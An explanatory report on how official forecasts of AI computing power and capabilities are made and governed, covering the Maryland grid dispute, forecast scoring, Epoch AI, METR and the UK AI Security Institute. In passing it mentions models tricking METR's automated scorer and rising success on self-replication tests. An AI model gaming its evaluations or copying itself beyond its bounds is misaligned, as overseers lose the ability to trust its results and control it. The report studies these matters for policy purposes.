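# How official forecasts of AI computing power and capabilities are produced and governed

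## What an official AI forecast is and how it can be judged

An official AI forecast is a statement about the future of artificial intelligence that a public body issues, commissions or adopts as a basis for policy or planning. Most concern how much computing power AI will use or what AI systems will be able to do. Governments and international bodies rely on them to plan electricity grids, write regulation and set defence policy. The forecasters work for ministries, grid operators, international panels and private research organisations. Few have a long track record, because most of their forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived.

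A decision about a power line in Maryland depends on a forecast of this kind. Public Service Enterprise Group (PSEG) wants to build the 67-mile Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project through Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties. According to WYPR's *New application deadline sought for Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project* (2026), PSEG argues that the state could face rolling blackouts without the line, while opponents expect it to serve only the data centres of northern Virginia. In April 2026 the state's Public Service Commission had still not ruled, partly because PSEG was in court with hundreds of landowners over access for its surveyors.

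The case for the Piedmont line rests on expected demand. PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid across 13 states, approved more than $5 billion of transmission projects in 2023, and its planning report attributed at least some of them to 7,500 megawatts of new data-centre load. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state agency that represents utility customers, quotes that report and attributes most of the need for the batch of projects that includes the line to data centres. In a later complaint to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the office calculated that PJM's rules had assigned Maryland customers $2 billion of the $22 billion in transmission costs advanced over three years. If the data centres arrive without the line, the blackouts PSEG warns of become a real possibility. Building the line for data centres that never arrive would leave customers paying for it for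 decades, after about 479 acres of forest had been cleared.

The forecast has kept changing. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel estimates that the figures utilities submitted for PJM's 2026 forecast would raise data-centre growth by 2030 from 33 gigawatts to about 60. Maryland's entire peak demand is about 12 gigawatts. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported in November 2026 that state ratepayer advocates and the grid's market monitor wanted PJM to postpone its December auction, in which it buys generating capacity, until it had removed data centres from the forecast. Advocates from five states made a similar demand to the federal regulator. According to Boursorama's *Les associations de défense des consommateurs demandent aux États-Unis de reporter*, the Maryland office called the forecast outdated and speculative, and PJM replied that a delay would not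 fix the supply shortage and that a price cap would help contain the cost.

### What the forecasts measure

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It can be measured in operations, chips or electrical power, and the Maryland dispute is about electrical power. Researchers usually measure the size of a single model's training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one calculation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. For example, a training run might use 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), with each chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% of that capacity going to useful work. The total would be 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Converting a forecast in megawatts into one in FLOP requires a further assumption about hardware, because newer chips perform more operations for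 the same energy.

Capability is what an AI system can do, and the evidence for it comes from tests or from real use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, notes that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum and the test can no longer tell them apart.

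The time horizon is one measure meant to avoid a fixed ceiling. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the system itself may take more or less time. A 50% success rate is far below the reliability most employers would want. In December 2025, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours.

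### Forecast, projection, scenario and target

In public debate, "forecast" can mean several kinds of statement, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what would make each one wrong.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with or without a probability. For example, PJM forecasts that data centres will add 33 gigawatts of demand by 2030. PJM plans supply around this forecast, which will have been wrong if they add only 15 gigawatts.

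A projection shows what would happen if stated assumptions held, and its maker does not claim that they will. For example, if a time horizon of five hours doubled every six months, it would reach 40 hours after eighteen months. If progress turned out to be slower, the assumed doubling time would be wrong, but the calculation would still be correct.

A scenario is a possible future, usually one of a set and usually without a probability. Sarma and colleagues mention one in which a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit or a public backlash causes a long stagnation in AI. A scenario can fairly be criticized if it was implausible from the start or didn't prepare planners for anything they needed, but it isn't refuted merely because it never happened.

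A target is a future value that a government wants to reach. For example, a government sets a target when it promises twenty times as much public AI computing capacity by 2030. If it falls short, its policy has failed, regardless of what its forecasters expected.

One of these kinds of statement can become another. A company's plan for a data centre is, in effect, its own target. Once the company asks a utility for power and the utility passes the request to the grid operator, the same number can become a forecast. If a developer approached three utilities about one campus, the total could even be counted three times unless somebody checked. This is roughly the Maryland complaint, and Inside Climate News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power* likewise traces much of the projected demand to data centres that developers may never build.

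Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) to structure scenarios, and warn against optimising around a single estimate. They model this approach on defence planners, who prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on its probability. The advice suits preparation for a sudden jump in capability better than it suits planning a power grid. The grid operator PJM has to buy a specific number of megawatts, and when it declines to pay for a scenario, it makes a judgement about that scenario's probability, even if it doesn't state it.

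### From raw data to policy

A forecast goes through roughly seven steps before it informs a decision. The steps overlap, and a small team may do several in an afternoon, but a ministry, a company or a funder can intervene in a different way at each one.

| Step | What happens | Where influence can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Researchers count chips, megawatts or FLOP, or test what models can do | Companies hold much of the data and choose what to release; funders decide which measurements exist at all |
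| Trend model | Analysts fit a curve to the past and extend it | The client can choose the variable, the starting year and the end date |
| Expert judgement | Experts adjust the curve or state probabilities | The organiser picks the experts and words the questions |
| Review | Outsiders check the data and assumptions | A company can withhold data from reviewers; a ministry can choose the reviewers |
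| Sign-off | A board or official takes responsibility for the result | A ministry can delay, soften or refuse it |
| Publication | The body releases its figures, with or without ranges, data and past errors | A ministry can choose the date and the headline; a funder can set terms for release |
| Use | Planners and regulators put a number into a budget, a rule or an auction | A ministry can reduce a range to one figure; companies can lobby over which |

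At PJM, companies are involved in the forecast from the start. PJM (2025) explained in a letter to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel that it develops a base forecast every year from data on energy usage. Utilities then request adjustments for large new loads such as data centres, and the parties dispute these adjustments. The Office of People's Counsel (2025) had asked for one transparent review process across all of PJM's zones. Under its proposal, a data centre would enter the forecast only if its developer had met set contractual and financial terms. Before connection, projects would also have to pass milestones such as control of a site and the ability to obtain enough hardware. PJM replied that it took the concerns seriously and had opened a fast-track process on large loads with its stakeholders.

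An agency that commissions a survey for the expert judgement step of a forecast could shift its headline date by decades through its choice of question, without altering any replies. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Framing the question differently under the same definition moved answers by a further ten to fifteen years.

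Funders matter most at the first step, because a trend model needs years of comparable data and somebody has to pay for them. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, separate measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. They predicted that if governments did not build their own capacity, the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. They wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the core datasets, search tools and indexes in-house, while contracting out some of the technical work. Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI developer, so the warning came partly from inside the industry. The proposal is less useful for forecasting because it would have governments seek no more information from companies than an ordinary customer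 could expect. Forecasters would therefore learn little about unreleased models or unannounced data centres, which they most want to know about.

Sarma and colleagues go further and ask that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own review illustrates how hard that is. RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts funded it, but language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text. The researchers directed and checked the drafts and found no sign that the models' errors were biased in one direction, though they acknowledged that the models might share blind spots.

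### How to score a forecast

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens, so scorers can measure it only once they know the outcome. For forecasts of quantities, the simplest check is bias, the average of forecast minus outcome. Suppose a grid operator's last five demand forecasts missed by +10, +6, −2, +8 and +3 gigawatts. The bias is +5 gigawatts, so the operator tends to overestimate demand, and customers have probably paid for capacity they did not need. Errors of +10 and −10 gigawatts would give a bias of zero even though both forecasts were far off, so scorers also look at the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign.

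If the forecaster gives ranges, one can check how often the outcomes fall inside them. Out of many 80% intervals, about 80% should contain the outcome. Lower coverage means that the forecaster was overconfident, while full coverage may mean that the ranges were too wide to be useful. Small samples can mislead, because even a forecaster whose 80% intervals are exactly right will see six or fewer out of ten outcomes fall inside them about one time in eight.

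For events that either happen or do not, the usual measure is the Brier score:

(probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For example, one forecaster might give a 70% chance that data centres will add at least 33 gigawatts to PJM's demand by the end of 2030, and another might give 95%. If it happens, the first scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. If it does not, they score 0.49 and 0.9025. The more confident forecaster therefore does better by about 0.09 if the event happens, but worse by about 0.41 if it does not.

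Over many events, forecasters can expect their best score by giving the probabilities they actually believe. If events of this sort happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always gives 70% averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who always gives 95% averages 0.2725, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. The 95% forecaster scores better than the 70% forecaster only if the events happen more than 82.5% of the time. The score is closely tied to calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a body is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives 70% will happen.

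A single outcome is almost no evidence about calibration. In the example, where the true rate is 70%, the overconfident forecaster scores better 70% of the time after one event and still about 15% of the time after ten independent events. Few AI forecasts have resolved so far, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses, and a median date of 2047 will not help anyone score the forecasters of 2026. Many official forecasts also give a single number with no probability, so a scorer could measure their bias but could not calculate a Brier score.

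The difference between a 70% and a 95% forecast can affect decisions long before anyone can score the forecasts. If a power line is worth its cost only when the demand has more than an 80% chance of arriving, the 95% forecast justifies building it but the 70% forecast doesn't.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Users who cannot wait for a forecast to be scored have to decide on other grounds whether to trust it. The standard account of those grounds comes from research on environmental policy. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) argues that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they increase the salience, credibility and legitimacy of the information at the same time. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines these qualities more fully, drawing on studies of water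 management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries.

Salience is how relevant the information is to a decision somebody faces, including whether it arrives in time. Credibility is whether the user believes the information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy is whether the user believes the process was unbiased and fair, and took account of the values and concerns of the people affected. All three are the audience's judgements, so a regulator in Washington can find a forecast credible even if a farmer in Carroll County does not.

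A body can have one of these qualities without the others because each depends on a different part of its work. Salience comes mostly from the choice of question and the timing, credibility from the methods and the people, and legitimacy from the procedure. The parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions in which they had little interest. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave priority to credibility in its early years, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but participants from developing countries still questioned a process that included so few of their own scientists. PJM's forecast is salient because an auction and several billion dollars of construction depend on it, but consumer advocates dispute its credibility and legitimacy. Even if its forecast of Virginia's data centres were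 perfectly accurate, a Maryland landowner could still ask why the power line should cross her farm.

Cash and colleagues also hold that each quality has a threshold, and that information below it fails to influence decisions however strong it is on the other two. This is plausible but hard to test. They claim only that thresholds exist and vary by issue and over time, so one can explain any failure afterwards by saying that some threshold was missed. *From regional climate models to usable information*, a later work on climate modelling, has the same problem, since it calls information usable if it is salient enough, credible enough and legitimate enough. The framework is better for listing the ways information can fail to influence decisions than for predicting which information will succeed, and it does not rank legitimacy above accuracy.

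Accuracy affects how a forecast is judged mainly through credibility. Cash and colleagues observe that people who cannot check the science themselves judge it by who took part, whether interests seemed to steer the result, and whether the organisation has been right before. Few AI forecasts have resolved, so people mostly lack a track record to go on and rely more on names and affiliations. Steps that improve a forecast in one respect can also weaken it in another. Involving policymakers in framing the questions makes a forecast more salient but may make it look political. The problem is sharper with AI companies, whose data would make a forecast more credible but whose presence gives everyone else a reason to doubt that it was fair.

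## Private organisations that supply the data and the forecasts

Three non-profit organisations supply much of the evidence behind official statements about AI progress. Epoch AI estimates how much compute developers used to train their models and combines results from many tests into a single capability index. METR, which has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, measures time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and experienced forecasters for probabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute now publishes its own trend estimates, but most governments still get these numbers from outside organisations.

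### From official documents back to the dataset

*Powerful Predictions*, a blog post about who uses AI forecasts, lists three official documents that refer to Epoch's work: the British government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose AI models, and the Dutch government's vision on generative AI. The blogger searched with the help of a language model, so the list may well be incomplete.

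The British discussion paper drew on Epoch's research into training trends, which draws on Epoch's own database of AI models. Epoch AI says the database now covers more than 3,200 systems from 1950 onwards. Epoch also advised the British technology department that year, according to an Epoch impact report that *Powerful Predictions* quotes. A department can properly cite its own adviser, but the citation is weaker confirmation than it looks. However, anyone can download the database for free and check the entries.

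The Commission's page also draws on Epoch AI's work. *Powerful Predictions* suggests that Epoch's research may have informed the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch also tracks which models reach that threshold, and in one count it identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were at or above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will pass such thresholds by 2028, uses Epoch's dataset as its main source, so an official who consulted both the count and the forecast would be relying on Epoch's data each time.

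A third example is the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who helped write the report, explained an early update to it in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They cited scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch built. They also cited an unnamed study, which found that the longest software tasks AI systems could complete half the time had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. The study is almost certainly METR's, because METR's figures closely match. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's figure for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, as 40 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives around 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5,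 released in August 2025.

These few citations mean that a mistake in one database could reach officials in London, Brussels and The Hague at once, with no second dataset to expose it. They do not prove that governments would have decided differently without these organisations.

### How Epoch estimates compute that nobody has disclosed

When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch copies the figure. When the developer publishes only the model's design and the amount of data, Epoch counts the operations. For a standard language model, it uses a rule of thumb:

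training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters trained once on 15 trillion tokens would use about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count.

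If a model's design is secret, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from the hardware instead. *Estimation*, Epoch's documentation of these methods, gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 whose training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch made educated guesses that the chip's peak speed was 125 trillion operations a second and that 30% of that went to useful work, which gave a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can, because the useful share of a chip's capacity is rarely public.

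When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. Its researchers fit an S-shaped curve relating compute to score for each test, using models whose compute they know. They use these curves to estimate the compute that would probably have produced the undisclosed model's scores, and combine the result with anything they know about the developer's chips. This only works if the model uses compute about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch restricted the comparison to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If a developer had found a much better training method, it would have reached the same scores with less compute, and Epoch's estimate would be too high.

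Epoch grades each entry by how uncertain its estimate is. A "Confident" estimate is meant to be within a factor of 3 of the true value 90% of the time, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is graded "Speculative" because Epoch had to piece together its hardware and training time from second-hand reports. For a speculative estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the range runs from just under 10²⁴ to more than 9 × 10²⁶, so the model could be far above the EU's threshold or ten times below it. A briefing that gives the central figure without the grade leaves out this uncertainty.

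Epoch does not appear to have published an estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and its documentation does not explain why. The most likely reason is that their test scores no longer give a usable estimate of compute. Near a perfect score, the S-shaped curve is almost flat, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about seven, a model that scores 51% would have used about 5% more compute than one that scores 50%. But a model that scores 99% would have used more than twice as much as one that scores 98%, so one mislabelled question could double the estimate.

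Training methods have also changed. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the progress of 2025 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, and note that the gains came largely without bigger training runs. Compute estimates based on a curve fitted to earlier models would therefore be too high, because they would count improvements from better training as evidence of more compute. For now, outsiders can be fairly sure that the leading models were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but they have little idea how much more.

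### How METR fits a time horizon

To measure how long each task takes a person, METR first hires and times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate if nobody finished the task. AI agents then attempt each of about 230 tasks several times. A computer scores every attempt as a pass or a fail, and people review the runs in which a model seems to have tricked the scorer.

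For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

METR estimates two numbers, h and β. h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the pair that makes the observed passes and fails most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

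The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks close to its 50% horizon, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

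Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained an error, which METR (2026) explained in a post on its modelling assumptions. The fit included a penalty on large values of β. Statisticians often use such penalties to keep a fit stable, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so the data determine the upper part of its curve, and a curve that is too shallow falls to 50% at too long a task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

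If horizons double every four months, that 20% correction moves a model back along the trend by only about five or six weeks. The ordinary uncertainty is far larger. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is about fifteen months of progress at the same rate.

METR's post also tested how the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would change under other reasonable choices, and under one deliberately artificial one.

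| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | About 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the 15-minute test, improving the model's record perversely lowers its time horizon. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the formula could fit those failures only with a shallow curve, which crossed 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced the failures with successes, the curve fell more steeply and the estimated time horizon dropped by three hours.

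METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. When it announced the current suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those (METR, 2026). None takes more than 30 hours. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The best models now fail too few, so their estimates depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR added the warning on 8 May 2026, when it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the chart.

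In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

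Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are contrived and its sample of people small and biased, and concludes that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin is right that a time in hours doesn't show whether AI can do a job, and METR agrees. Its tasks involve no colleagues, have clear criteria for success and suit someone new to the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new contractor could do in two hours. But errors in the human times don't necessarily make the trend wrong. If METR's contractors took twice as long as real experts on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error were proportionally larger for longer tasks, which is possible because METR estimates the times for most of its longest tasks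 instead of measuring them.

A more serious objection is that progress on checkable tasks may be faster than progress on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Company data are also flawed, because employees choose what to delegate and the company chooses what to release, but they are more relevant to what a labour ministry wants to know.

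The limit on how long a task METR's chart can measure matters to planners, because Sarma and colleagues propose that governments revise their assumptions about AI timelines when systems can complete several-week software projects on their own. Before November, METR's suite had no task long enough to show whether a model had reached that point. In January, METR (2026) had already published a note in which a main author on the original research complained that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

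### The record of expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute bases its forecasts on people's judgements. Its best-known exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks such as AI or biological weapons. Participants gave probabilities, debated them and revised them. Many of the questions concern 2050 or 2100, but a few about AI have been settled, and in 2025 the institute published the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

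| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, the Brier score works out at about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four results aren't independent, though, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and the forecasts on every question about them were wrong in the same direction. The participants also finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT.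 Across all the tournament's resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, and the same bias seems to have persisted. In 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A government could correct for this by shifting every forecast towards faster progress. This would be reasonable for forecasts of test scores, but much riskier for forecasts of what AI will do in offices and laboratories, where *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the extrapolators have been too optimistic about capability.

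The tournament result also bears on an older argument about whom to put on a panel. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb Research, reports that outside forecasters did about as well as American intelligence analysts when both groups used prediction markets. Many people believe that superforecasters beat the analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts could read classified material. That figure comes from a comparison in which both the people and the method of combining their answers differed. A research team combined the forecasters' answers with a carefully tuned algorithm, while the analysts traded against one another in an internal prediction market.

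Leech and Yagudin found few studies that asked both groups the same questions under the same conditions. Their review does not show that experts are better, and superforecasters may still be the better choice in fields where experts are committed to a theory. But it removes the main reason to assume that a ministry could hire a few superforecasters and leave out AI researchers. A ministry that did so would have got the worse forecast on the four AI questions above. It should probably pay as much attention to how it combines the answers as to whom it asks.

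### Who pays and who grants access

Philanthropists have paid for most of the measurement of AI, although Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that companies would fund it if governments didn't. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR's funding comes mainly from private philanthropies, including the Audacious Project. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, has been a major supporter of Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute. It also commissioned a long list of AI forecasting questions from Arb Research. No one has shown that Open Philanthropy influenced a result, but a funder with strong views about AI risk can still affect which questions get asked, by paying for some and not others.

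METR takes no money from AI companies, and a staff member told Mother Jones (*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026) that this limited the pressure to adjust its findings. It does accept free computing credits from the major developers in exchange for helping to test their models. The credits matter less than access to unreleased models and internal records, which a company can withdraw at any time.

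In 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times, measured on Epoch's capability index, so METR's finding depended on another private organisation's scale. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. About two weeks later, OpenAI published research on its own models, using a similar measure and richer data, and found only a small increase in the rate of progress. The two companies may differ, but outsiders can't tell without the redacted evidence.

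One of the METR report's authors also received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and has since changed its policy so that staff in that position must withdraw. It reported that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time, and had acknowledged in May that some had strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR deserves credit for making these disclosures voluntarily, since it is not subject to the kind of rule that binds a bank examiner.

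Epoch faced its most serious difficulty over FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems; earlier models had solved at most about 2%. Epoch revealed around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known who the client was. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

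The public version of o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had reported a higher score, but for an earlier version that used more computing power on each answer, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. Later that year, Bengio and colleagues presented FrontierMath scores to policymakers as evidence of progress.

METR faced a smaller version of the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, which did unusually well on some public tasks. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them, and Anthropic said it had not. METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, but METR could not inspect the training data. Epoch had at least withheld a set of FrontierMath problems from OpenAI. If an OpenAI model does much better on the problems OpenAI could read than on equally hard withheld ones, Epoch has reason to suspect that the model was trained on them, without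 having to rely on the company's assurances.

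## The United Kingdom: measured trends and government scenarios

The British government now produces some of its own information about AI progress. Its AI Security Institute tests the leading models and publishes how quickly their abilities are growing. The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, has written five scenarios for 2030 that departments use to test their policies. Neither body calls its work a forecast, but the government uses the work of both in its planning.

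### A testing body inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has no statute of its own, so the technology secretary answers to Parliament for it and can change its remit without new legislation. The government did so in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the OECD, the institute kept its work on model safety and began covering AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI.

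In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, UK ministers argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests bearing on national security because these require very sensitive knowledge. The second argument is better, because a tester cannot check whether a model reveals a classified detail of a weapon without knowing that detail, and a ministry is unlikely to share it with a non-profit.

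The AI Security Institute has no legal power to make developers provide their models. It relies on agreements with them, and says its staff have "priority access to top models". The OECD lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models the institute tests before and after release. Because the institute fits its trends to the most capable models at each date, progress would look slower than it was if a developer withheld its best model.

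The institute is publicly funded, so it does not depend on donors as METR does, but its department has its own interests. When the UK government announced the institute's new name, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services and scientific research. The government's Sovereign AI unit negotiated the partnership, which does not involve testing, but the same minister was responsible for testing Anthropic's models and for promoting a deal that needed Anthropic's goodwill.

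In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public account of its results, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 models. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. Success rates on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though the institute had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. The institute also asked people with no scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet. This study is probably more informative for a security ministry than models' test scores,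 because it measures what people can do with AI's help.

Outsiders can check little of this. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and it aggregates results to show trends without ranking developers. Both choices are defensible, but readers have to trust the institute's account of how hard the tasks are.

### How the cyber estimate changed

The figure that a planner is most likely to take from the Trends Report is its estimate of how quickly AI models are improving at cyberattacks. The institute used METR's time-horizon method on tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling about every eight months. The executive summary gives this figure without qualification. The institute explains only in the main text that eight months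 is an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress might well be faster.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute internally revised its estimate to 4.7 months, and in May it explained the revision in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By then it had tested two more models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both substantially exceeded the old and new trends. If the February estimate first became public in May, anyone outside government who used the institute's estimate for planning had an outdated figure for three months.

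Small differences in doubling time have large effects, because growth over a period is

2^(months ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this to a model with an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, the institute's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Doubling time | Growth after one year | Growth after two years | 16-minute horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
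| 8 months (November 2025) | 2.8 times | 8 times | About 2 hours |
| 5.0 months | 5.3 times | 28 times | About 7½ hours |
| 4.7 months (February 2026) | 5.9 times | 34 times | About 9 hours |
| 4.1 months | 7.6 times | 58 times | About 15½ hours |

A hospital planning its defences for the next two years would therefore have expected AI to manage two-hour attacks if it used the November estimate, and attacks longer than a working day if it used the February one. The doubling times of 4.1 and 5.0 months are the shortest and longest the institute found when it left out one model at a time. It concluded that the trend does not depend on any single model. That is fair for the trend's direction, but leaving out one model could still raise the growth a planner expects over two years from 34-fold to 58-fold.

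Part of the revision may come from the different starting dates. The Trends Report's chart begins in early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. If progress sped up then, a curve that starts in 2023 averages slower years with faster ones. The institute also changed its main measure from a 50% success rate to 80%, but this can't explain the revision, because its November estimate was eight months at both rates.

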